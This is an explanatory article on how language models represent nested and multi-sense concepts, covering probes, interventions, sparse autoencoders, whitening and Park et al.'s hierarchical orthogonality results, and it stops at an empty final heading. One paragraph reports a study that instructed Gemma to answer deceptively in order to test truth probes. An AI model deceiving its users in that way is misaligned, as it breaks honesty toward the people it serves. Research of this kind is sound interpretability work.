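# How neural networks represent hierarchical and multi-sense concepts

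## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept?

A neural network is a program that turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer rescales and mixes the numbers using a set of multipliers, then applies a nonlinear function to the results. A training procedure adjusts the multipliers over many examples until the outputs are right. A list of numbers is called a vector, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study these points find human categories in their layout. For example, the vectors for animals may lie apart from the vectors for furniture. In this field, a concept is an everyday category of this kind, and in practice it is treated as the set of words or inputs to which it applies. Two sorts of concept make the layout hard to describe. Some concepts contain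 others, as *animal* contains *dog*, and some have a single name with several meanings, as *bank* does.

### One sentence through a language model

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The farmer fed the", the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector at each position. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the final "the" gains some information about "farmer" and "fed". The other update, from a component called a multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the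 field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the vector after any layer as the starting vector plus all the updates added so far. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and in a real model it has hundreds or thousands of entries.

After the last layer the model has to turn the activation into a prediction. It holds one fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector, and takes the inner product of the final activation with each of them: multiply matching entries, then add up the results. A function called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation for the context $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of the token $y$,

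$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right).$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that vectors have two entries, the vocabulary has six words, and "The farmer fed the" produces the final activation (1, 0.5). The table below shows the resulting prediction, using invented unembedding vectors. We will use the last column shortly.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Inner product with (1, 0.5) | Probability as next word | Inner product with (1, 1) |
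|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 49% | 4 |
| horse | (2, 2) | 3.0 | 30% | 4 |
| trout | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 18% | 4 |
| car | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 2% | 0 |
| table | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 1% | 0 |
| idea | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.3% | −2 |

### Concepts as directions

The vector (1, 1) has an inner product of 4 with every animal's vector and of 0 or less with the others, so a threshold of 2 separates the animals from the rest of the six words. Neither entry of a word's vector is enough on its own, because "trout" and "car" have the same first entry, and "dog" and "table" have the same second entry. In this toy vocabulary, (1, 1) is a concept vector for *animal*.

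The linear representation hypothesis is, informally, the claim that high-level concepts in real networks correspond to directions in some representation space (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*). The idea owes much to a 2013 finding that the step from the word vector for "king" to the one for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender.

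*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample is not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. Their survey shows that results can change with the dataset or with how the concept is defined. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the items on one test of analogies and under 30% on a larger test. In a network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black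 pieces from white only 62 to 75% of the time. This looked like evidence against linearity until linear classifiers distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy.

The mathematical arguments for linear structure start from the softmax formula above, so they cover only the final layer, but experimenters tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

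### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. To probe for *animal*, the researcher collects sentences and marks whether a chosen word in each names an animal. The researcher then records the activation $h$ at that word in some layer, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w^{\top}h + b$ is positive for animals and negative for other words. The fitted $w$ is a concept vector.

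A probe can learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. When activations have thousands of entries, a linear probe has thousands of free weights, enough to fit a few hundred examples whatever their labels, so only its score on held-out examples counts. Even that score can be misleading, because "dog" may appear in both the training and the held-out sentences, and a probe that has memorised the right label for "dog" needs no general notion of an animal. To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict these labels, which it could do only by memorising them. They called the first probe's score minus the second's the probe's selectivity. When they tagged parts of speech from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, the accuracy was about the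 same as from a random representation, and only the selectivity differed.

A control probe should score at about chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), an experiment on small sequence models, control probes for a parity task scored between 49.8 and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that linear probes tend to be selective and non-linear ones less so, which is one reason linear probes are the most common.

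An intervention changes an activation and lets the rest of the network run on. In the toy example, subtract the concept vector (1, 1) from the activation (1, 0.5). The result is (0, −0.5), and the combined probability of the three animals drops from 96% to 23%. At the final layer such an effect is plain arithmetic. In a middle layer it is a discovery, because the later layers might have ignored the change. Besides adding and subtracting vectors, experimenters erase a direction $w$ by replacing $h$ with

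$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^{2}}\,w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ for a later layer to read, or they copy the component along $w$ from one input's activation into another's and watch whether the output follows.

Both tools need somebody to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns from activations alone, without labels, and it has two halves. The encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as the activation has entries. The decoder holds a vector $d_i$ for each latent and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i$, plus a constant. Training minimises

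$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

and the second term, with its weight $\lambda$, makes it costly to have many latents active at once. A common variant drops this term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. The bet behind the design is that a network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, an idea called superposition, and that only a few of them matter for any one word.

This training doesn't label the latents, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and guesses what they share. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers used this method to find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. Latents for broad concepts are less dependable because, as the dictionary grows, they can split into latents for narrower concepts or stop activating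 on some examples of the broad one.

### Readable and used

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but it does not show that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. When they probed the trained networks for tense, the probes still scored around 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks that had seen every tense scored about the same. Memorised words cannot explain the result, because the target words in the probe's test data never occurred in its training data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started. With random starting vectors, one architecture's score fell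 from 82% to 61%, still above chance.

The same gap appears in a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they align with the vector of a truth probe for the same layer, and again by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Only two latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Erasing latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were erased. Erasing latents that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and erasing random ones flipped 1%. The latents aligned only with the probe therefore had some effect, but much less than the probe alone would suggest. These percentages should be generalized cautiously,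 because they come from one probe on one model and the autoencoder reconstructed the activations imperfectly.

A network's reliance on a concept can also change during training while the concept remains just as readable. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked twelve linguistic properties through the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published training snapshots. At each snapshot, they measured how much of the prediction error's sensitivity to the activations lay in the probe's directions. For several properties, the probe's score rose and levelled off, while the sensitivity in those directions peaked and then fell.

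Interventions are therefore the stronger evidence, though they are more informative when they change the output than when they don't. If erasing a direction changes the output, the network was relying on something in that direction. When the output stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### A direction or a set of examples

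People use the word "concept" for both a vector and the set of things it picks out, but different vectors can pick out the same set. In the table, (2, 1) gives the animals scores of 5 or more and everything else 1 or less, so it separates the animals as well as (1, 1) does. The set also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold for (1, 1) from 2 to −1 adds "car" and "table" to the animals and leaves out only "idea", so the same direction now picks out physical things. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a concept is best defined as a set, because researchers interpret a latent from the examples that activate it and rarely from its vector.

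Philosophers know well that a small set of examples does not settle a concept's meaning. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything that falls under it, from its meaning, which includes facts such as that a cat is an animal. In images that people recognise as aeroplanes, an image network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe a practical case in which a vector that a researcher fits to striped images and labels "striped" may also encode red. The vector's meaning depends on the examples used to fit the probe, especially the counterexamples.

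### Several meanings in a word, several concepts in a unit

Polysemanticity, a property of a network's units (single neurons or latents), is different from polysemy, which is a property of words. "Bank" is polysemous because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the sentence around it. Räz cites a polysemantic neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars, although no word covers the two. A network could have a unit dedicated to each sense of "bank" and still be full of neurons like that one. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons must use some neurons for several concepts. Zhang and colleagues caution that the inputs that activate a unit always form some set, and that calling the unit polysemantic partly means that human language has no word for that set.

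### Nested concepts and scattered ones

Testing whether a network encodes a hierarchy requires a list of which concepts fall under which. The usual source is WordNet, an English database built by hand at Princeton University. Each entry is a word sense, so a river bank and a financial bank have separate entries, and is-a links connect each sense to a more general one. From *dog*, the links lead up through *canine*, *carnivore* and *mammal* to *animal*. Linguists call the general term the hypernym and the specific one the hyponym; they are also called the parent and child. Park et al. used WordNet in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

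WordNet's entries match a language model's vocabulary only roughly. A model has one unembedding vector for the token "bank", however many senses WordNet lists. Many other concepts have no single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, who belongs under *baseball player* but whose name takes several tokens.

Two more fundamental problems underlie these practical ones. First, concepts are nested. Every dog is an animal, so a probe for *dog* whose negative examples are cars, tables and ideas can get a perfect score by detecting animals. The vector (1, 1) would pass that test even though it isn't specific to dogs. Second, the examples of a single label can form separate clusters. The activations for "bank" may cluster in one place when the text is about money and in another when it is about rivers, with the activations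 of unrelated words in between. The examples of the label then do not fill a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and any single linear threshold that includes both clusters also includes the unrelated words.

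## How can vectors encode that a dog is a kind of animal?

In the six-word vocabulary above, both (1, 1) and (2, 1) separate the animals from everything else, but adding them to the activation has different effects. The vector (1, 1) has an inner product of 4 with each of "dog", "horse" and "trout", so adding it doesn't change the odds among the three. Adding (2, 1) raises the odds of animals against other words, but it also multiplies the odds of "dog" against "trout" by $e^2$, or about 7, because its inner products with the three animals are 7, 6 and 5.

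Park et al. built a theory of hierarchy on this difference in their 2025 paper on WordNet concepts. They argued that a vector for *animal* should not affect the choice among animals, and derived from this that a parent concept's vector must be perpendicular to the differences between its children's vectors. But whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, and it is not obvious which inner product to use in a language model.

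### Choosing an inner product

A model's predictions depend on unembedding vectors only through their inner products with activations, so training does not fix the angle between one unembedding vector and another. For example, we can double the first entry of every unembedding vector in the six-word table and halve the first entry of the activation. "Dog" moves from (3, 1) to (6, 1) and the activation moves from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), but the score of "dog" is still 3.5, and the other scores don't change either. However, the angle between the step from "trout" to "dog" and the step from "idea" to "horse" changes from 90 degrees to 53 degrees. More generally, for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ keeps the predictions the same but can change the angles.

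In the 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, three of the four researchers had already proposed a way to choose an inner product. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product makes the vectors of causally separable concepts orthogonal, meaning their inner product is zero.

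A causal inner product also connects two vectors for a concept like gender. The first is a difference between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". The second is a change to the activation that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting separable concepts. Park and colleagues proved that the inner product converts the first vector into the second, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. A researcher can then find the first vector from word pairs, convert it, and use the result to steer the model.

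To estimate the inner product without listing every concept, they assumed that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about one concept through its value on a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for instance, says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption ties the causal inner product to the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, though it leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for setting these numbers and took the simplest choice:

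$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b.$$

Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, that is, changing coordinates so that they vary equally in every direction and without correlation, and then taking ordinary inner products:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right), \qquad \ell(x) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}\lambda(x).$$

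Whitening leaves the predictions unchanged and removes the effect of the arbitrary matrix $A$ on the angles between vectors. If two copies of a model differ only by such a matrix, the angles between their whitened vectors are the same.

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Most of the concepts were grammatical, such as the change from a singular noun to its plural. The vectors for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as two verb endings or two pairs of languages. When they added the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. When they added the largest multiple of that vector, "king" was no longer among the top five.

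### What adding "animal" must leave unchanged

The 2023 method needs pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen". The concept *animal* has no such pairs, because no word is just like "dog" except for not being an animal. Park et al. therefore start from sets of words. $Y(w)$ is the set of tokens to which the concept $w$ applies, and a concept $z$ falls under $w$ if $Y(z)$ is a subset of $Y(w)$. The contrast between dog and cat falls under *mammal* because both are mammals. The contrast between dog and eagle does not, because an eagle is not a mammal.

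They then define when a vector $v_w$ represents $w$. Adding any positive multiple of $v_w$ to the activation must raise the probability of $w$. It must not change any concept that is causally separable from $w$, or any contrast that lies wholly inside or wholly outside $w$. The condition on contrasts is new in the 2025 paper. Without it, a blend of *animal* and *mammal* could count as the vector for *animal*.

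The softmax makes this requirement easy to check. Adding $v$ to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ by

$$v^{\top}\left(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\right),$$

whatever the activation was before.

In a two-dimensional example in whitened coordinates, every mammal word lies at (2, 2), every bird word at (2, −2) and every plant word at (0, 0). Suppose the vector for *animal* is (2, 0). Adding it to the activation raises the score of each mammal word by 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4 and each bird word by 2 × 2 + 0 × (−2) = 4, and leaves plant scores unchanged. The odds of a mammal against a plant go up by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, and the odds of a mammal against a bird don't change. The vector (2, 1) would also separate animals from plants, but it violates the requirement because it raises mammal scores by 6 and bird scores by only 2.

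### Giving concept vectors a length

The first theorem in Park et al. follows almost directly. Adding $v_w$ must not change the log-odds between any two words inside $w$, so both words must have the same inner product with $v_w$. The same argument applies to any two words outside $w$. Since adding $v_w$ raises the probability of $w$, the words inside must have the larger inner product. Moving the origin of the space then sets the inner product for outside words to zero. If there are as many linearly independent concept vectors as dimensions, a single choice of origin works for all of them.

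In the exact theory, therefore, "cat", "dog" and "trout" all count equally as animals, and none can be more typical than another. Park et al. expect a trained model only to approximate this, with inner products that scatter around two values by much less than the gap between them.

So far the requirement has fixed only the direction of $v_w$, because any positive multiple would satisfy it too. The theorem supplies a natural length. Take the unit vector in the direction of $v_w$, find its inner product with the words in $w$, and use that number as the length of $v_w$. The membership readout

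$$\frac{v_w^{\top}g(y)}{\|v_w\|^2}$$

is then 1 for every word in $w$ and 0 for every other word. In the example, these are the readouts if *mammal* is (2, 2) and *bird* is (2, −2):

| Concept vector | Squared length | Mammal words (2, 2) | Bird words (2, −2) | Plant words (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* (2, 0) | 4 | (4 + 0)/4 = 1 | (4 + 0)/4 = 1 | 0 |
| *mammal* (2, 2) | 8 | (4 + 4)/8 = 1 | (4 − 4)/8 = 0 | 0 |
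| *bird* (2, −2) | 8 | (4 − 4)/8 = 0 | (4 + 4)/8 = 1 | 0 |

The lengths matter when one concept is subtracted from another. With the lengths in the table, *mammal* minus *animal* is (0, 2), which is at right angles to *animal*. If both vectors had length 1, the difference would be about (−0.29, 0.71), which is not at right angles to *animal*.

### Four kinds of right angle

The second theorem, which Park et al. call hierarchical orthogonality, has four parts. Two involve a third level of the hierarchy, so the example needs a third dimension. Suppose that all the mammals are dogs or cats, with the dog words at (2, 2, 4) and the cat words at (2, 2, −2), and let the vectors for *dog* and *cat* be those points. Every other vector gets a third entry of 0. The readouts still work. The inner product of *dog* with the dog words is 24, the squared length of *dog*, and with the cat words it is 4 +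 4 − 8 = 0. The vector for *mammal* still has an inner product of 8 with both.

| What is at right angles | In symbols | Check in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A parent and the step from it to its child | $v_w \perp v_z - v_w$ | *animal* · (*mammal* − *animal*) = (2, 0, 0) · (0, 2, 0) = 0 |
| A parent and the step between two of its children | $v_w \perp v_{z_1} - v_{z_0}$ | *animal* · (*bird* − *mammal*) = (2, 0, 0) · (0, −4, 0) = 0 |
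| The step between two concepts and the step between two children of one of them | $v_{w_1} - v_{w_0} \perp v_{z_1} - v_{z_0}$ | (*mammal* − *bird*) · (*dog* − *cat*) = (0, 4, 0) · (0, 0, 6) = 0 |
| Two successive steps down the hierarchy | $v_{w_1} - v_{w_0} \perp v_{w_2} - v_{w_1}$ | (*mammal* − *animal*) · (*dog* − *mammal*) = (0, 2, 0) · (0, 0, 4) = 0 |

The step from *animal* to *bird*, (0, −2, 0), is at right angles to *animal* as well.

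The encoding depends on the parent's vector being at right angles to the step from parent to child. Adding *mammal* minus *animal* raises the scores of mammal words by 8 − 4 = 4, lowers those of bird words by 4, and leaves those of plant words unchanged. The step is therefore the vector for the contrast between mammals and other animals. Adding *animal* must not change that contrast. Under the causal inner product, the vector that shifts a contrast points the same way as the difference between its words, so *animal* must be at right angles to the step.

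The other right angles follow by subtraction. *Animal* is orthogonal to both *mammal* minus *animal* and *bird* minus *animal*, so it is orthogonal to their difference, *bird* minus *mammal*. For the same reason, *mammal* is orthogonal to *dog* minus *cat*. *Bird* is also orthogonal to *dog* minus *cat*, because dogs and cats both lie outside *bird* and adding *bird* must not favour either. So *mammal* minus *bird* is orthogonal to *dog* minus *cat* too. *Dog* and *mammal* have the same inner product with *animal*, so *animal* is orthogonal to *dog* minus *mammal*. *Mammal* is also orthogonal to *dog* minus *mammal*, because it is the parent of *dog*. Subtracting again shows that the successive steps, *mammal* minus *animal* and *dog* minus *mammal*, are orthogonal.

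Together these results let anyone take the vector for *dog* apart:

$$\underbrace{(2,2,4)}_{\text{dog}} = \underbrace{(2,0,0)}_{\text{animal}} + \underbrace{(0,2,0)}_{\text{mammal}-\text{animal}} + \underbrace{(0,0,4)}_{\text{dog}-\text{mammal}}.$$

The geometry can encode that a dog is a kind of animal because the vector for *dog* is the vector for *animal* plus perpendicular pieces for what makes a dog more specific. The encoding is one-way, since not every animal is a dog. The inner product of the two vectors is 4, which is all of *animal*'s squared length but only a sixth of *dog*'s. Each step down the hierarchy adds a perpendicular piece, so vectors get longer as concepts get narrower, from 2 for *animal* to 2.8 for *mammal* and 4.9 for *dog*.

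### Categories as polytopes

Some concepts are a choice among several values, such as the class of an animal, which can be mammal, bird, reptile or fish. Park et al. represent such a concept by the convex hull of the vectors for its values, the smallest convex region that contains them. For two values this is a line segment, for three it is usually a triangle, and in general it is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. In the example, the segment from (2, 2) to (2, −2) represents the choice between mammal and bird. It passes through the tip of the vector for *animal* and is perpendicular to that vector.

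Any list of concepts has a convex hull, however, even *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*. To describe natural categories specifically, Park et al. add the condition that the model can assign any probabilities to the values. They prove that the vectors then form a simplex, which is a polytope whose $k$ corners span $k-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle. If the vectors for *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* lay on one line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammals against birds. When they form a triangle, moving towards *fish* at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged.

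The hierarchy is then made up of simplices. One simplex separates animals from plants, another separates mammals, birds, reptiles and fish within the animals, and another separates elephants, tigers and dogs within the mammals. Each lies in its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to the others, by the orthogonality theorem. Mathematicians call this combination a direct sum. Moving within the simplex for kinds of mammal changes the odds of dogs against tigers without changing the odds of animals against plants.

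According to Park et al., a sparse autoencoder's latents for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* would all share the *animal* component, which could make them hard to tell apart. Latents for *animal*, *mammal* minus *animal* and *bird* minus *animal* would be cleanly separate and just as easy to interpret.

### Fitting vectors to WordNet

The main experiments use Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet entry, Park et al. collected the words in it and in every entry below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept entries with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

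The obvious estimate of a concept vector is the average of its words' whitened vectors. It works poorly, because the readouts of individual words vary widely. Park et al. use a form of linear discriminant analysis instead, a classical method that looks for a direction in which the members of a class agree with each other and differ from everything else. If $\mu$ is the average of the members' vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the estimate is

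$$v_w = \left(u^{\top}\mu\right)u, \qquad u = \frac{\Sigma^{\dagger}\mu}{\|\Sigma^{\dagger}\mu\|},$$

where $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse, a stand-in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Multiplying by it shrinks the directions in which the members disagree. Because some concepts have only a few dozen words in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the raw covariance would be unreliable, and the researchers stabilise it with a standard statistical correction.

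The factor $u^{\top}\mu$ sets the vector's length so that the words used for the fit have an average readout of exactly 1. Because the fit guarantees this average, Park et al. tested the vectors on new words. They fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's words and computed the readout for the other 30%. For most concepts, the average for these held-out words was close to 1, as the theory predicts for members, and the average for random words from the vocabulary was close to 0. They then shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that each concept became an arbitrary group, and fitted the concept vectors again. The held-out words now had readouts close to 0, so the result for the real groups depends on how the model arranges related words.

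### Adding a parent vector

The theory also predicts that adding the vector for a parent contrast will change that contrast but not the contrasts among the children. For three cases, Park et al. report the average change in log-odds over all pairs of words and its standard deviation.

| Vector added | Change in the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
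| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the plant-to-animal vector typically multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word barely change on average. The standard deviation of 1.22 in log-odds is a factor of more than three, however, so the odds for a particular mammal and reptile can change noticeably. The large changes in the parent contrasts are somewhat inflated because Park et al. fitted the vectors for this table to all the words, with none held out. As with any intervention at the final layer, the effect is simple arithmetic, so these numbers don't show how earlier layers process animals.

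### Measuring the right angles

For every noun concept, Park et al. computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child. A cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it is 0 for a right angle. The values were close to 0, as the theorem predicts, and so were the cosines between successive steps down the hierarchy. When the researchers centred the unembedding vectors but did not whiten them, the parent's vector was no longer at a right angle to the step to its child. This fits the proof, which depends on the causal inner product, but it also means that the pattern appears in the whitened space and not in the raw one.

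Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the experiment needs controls. When Park et al. replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines were far from 0. More troublingly, the right angles remained when the unembedding vectors were shuffled, because every word of the child is also a word of the parent. Suppose that the parent's $N$ words have random vectors that are orthogonal to each other, each with squared length $d$. The parent's average then has an inner product of $d/N$ both with itself and with the average of any subset of the words. The difference between the two averages is therefore orthogonal to the parent's average, whatever the words mean.

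To break this link, Park et al. sampled 70% of each concept's words separately, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, which is large in magnitude for vectors with so many dimensions. They concluded that the orthogonality reflects meaning, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes this, arguing that the same orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere.

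Across the whole hierarchy, the cosines between concept vectors roughly follow the distances in WordNet, and siblings such as *bird* and *mammal* have similar vectors. After shuffling, parents and children still look alike because they share words, but siblings no longer look alike. Park et al. say that their theory predicts the similarity between siblings, since siblings share their parent's component. The similarity is a real finding about Gemma, but it doesn't follow from the right angles alone. In the worked example, *mammal* and *bird* share the component (2, 0), yet their inner product is 4 − 4 = 0, because their remaining components point in opposite directions.

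The verb hierarchy gave similar results, as did the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, where Park et al. again found vectors for most concepts and the same right angles. For the pictures of triangles for mammals, birds and fish, the researchers had GPT-4 generate lists of animals and plants and checked them by hand, because WordNet's subdivisions of *animal* include unfamiliar or overlapping groups such as *chordate*, *young* and *domestic animal*.

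### Where the theory stops

The theorems describe how exact concept vectors must be arranged if they exist, but not why training would produce them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation in which hierarchical geometry does not require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

A model also cannot have exact vectors for every concept it knows. If a weighted sum of the vectors for concepts that share no words is zero, taking its inner product with the vector of a word from one concept leaves only that concept's term, so each weight must be zero. The concept vectors are therefore linearly independent, and Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space can contain at most 2,048 of them. English has far more separate categories than that, so the theory can only hold in Gemma-2B approximately or for a selection of concepts.

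The experiments cover only the output layer. Whitening uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors, and a middle layer has no vocabulary of its own from which to compute one. Park et al. call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question, and later work has begun to examine it with other methods.

Relying on the vocabulary also excludes names made of several tokens, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* points out, and the minimum of 50 words removes many narrow concepts. The concepts that Park et al. show for Gemma under *animal* go down to groups such as *carnivore* and *even-toed ungulate*, and *dog* has no vector of its own.

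WordNet lists the senses of a word separately, but the word sets merge them. A word belongs to a concept's set if any of its senses falls under that concept, so "crane" is in the sets for both *bird* and *machine*. The theory therefore requires the token's single unembedding vector to have a readout of 1 for both concepts. Adding the vector for *bird* to the activation would then make "crane" more likely even in a sentence about a building site.

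## Is the measured orthogonality a fact about language or about high dimensions?

When Park et al. shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles disappeared only once they also sampled the parent's and the child's words separately. So some of the measured orthogonality has nothing to do with meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues think this is true of nearly all of it. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they call the orthogonality and the polytopes "a trivial consequence of the whitening transformation and the high dimensionality" of the space.

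### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues reran the original code on emotion words, which should not have produced the same geometry. They had ChatGPT list the words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. Since joy and sadness are opposites, they expected the joy words to have negative values along the sadness vector. Instead, the values were scattered around zero, and the plot looked much like the ones for animals.

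They then made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. One included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots showed the same right angles, and the category vectors formed simplices, as those for mammals, birds and fish had. Finally, they returned to the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in a model before training. The right angles and polytopes were still there.

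A commenter on an earlier version of the post *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models* suspected that ChatGPT's lists were not random enough and drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These sets also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, and the right angles were less exact.

### Whitening and random directions

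Part of the explanation is that whitening can make vectors orthogonal. Suppose four words have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first two are nearly identical in direction, with a cosine of 0.98, and (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. Whitening divides each entry by its standard deviation, which is 10 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The vectors become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both cosines are now 0.

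If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors orthogonal. (Strictly, centring the vectors first leaves a small negative cosine between them, the same for every pair.) Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly so, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are. A random vector of length 1 in $n$ dimensions has entries of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of $n$ terms of size about $1/n$ with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term:

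$$\sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For vectors of length 1 the inner product is also the cosine. Its typical size is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so we should expect a cosine near zero between two unrelated concepts in Gemma even if the model had no structure. Golechha and colleagues raise the same objection to the 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis. In that paper's test of 27 concepts, the few pairs that were not nearly orthogonal are therefore more informative than the many that were.

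However, random directions don't explain the right angles in a hierarchy. A parent's vector $p$ is orthogonal to the step $z - p$ to its child only if $p$ and $z$ overlap by a specific amount, $p^{\top}z = \|p\|^2$. If $p$ and $z$ are random vectors of equal length, $p^{\top}z$ is close to 0 and the cosine between $p$ and $z - p$ is about −0.71.

### Bleggs and rubes

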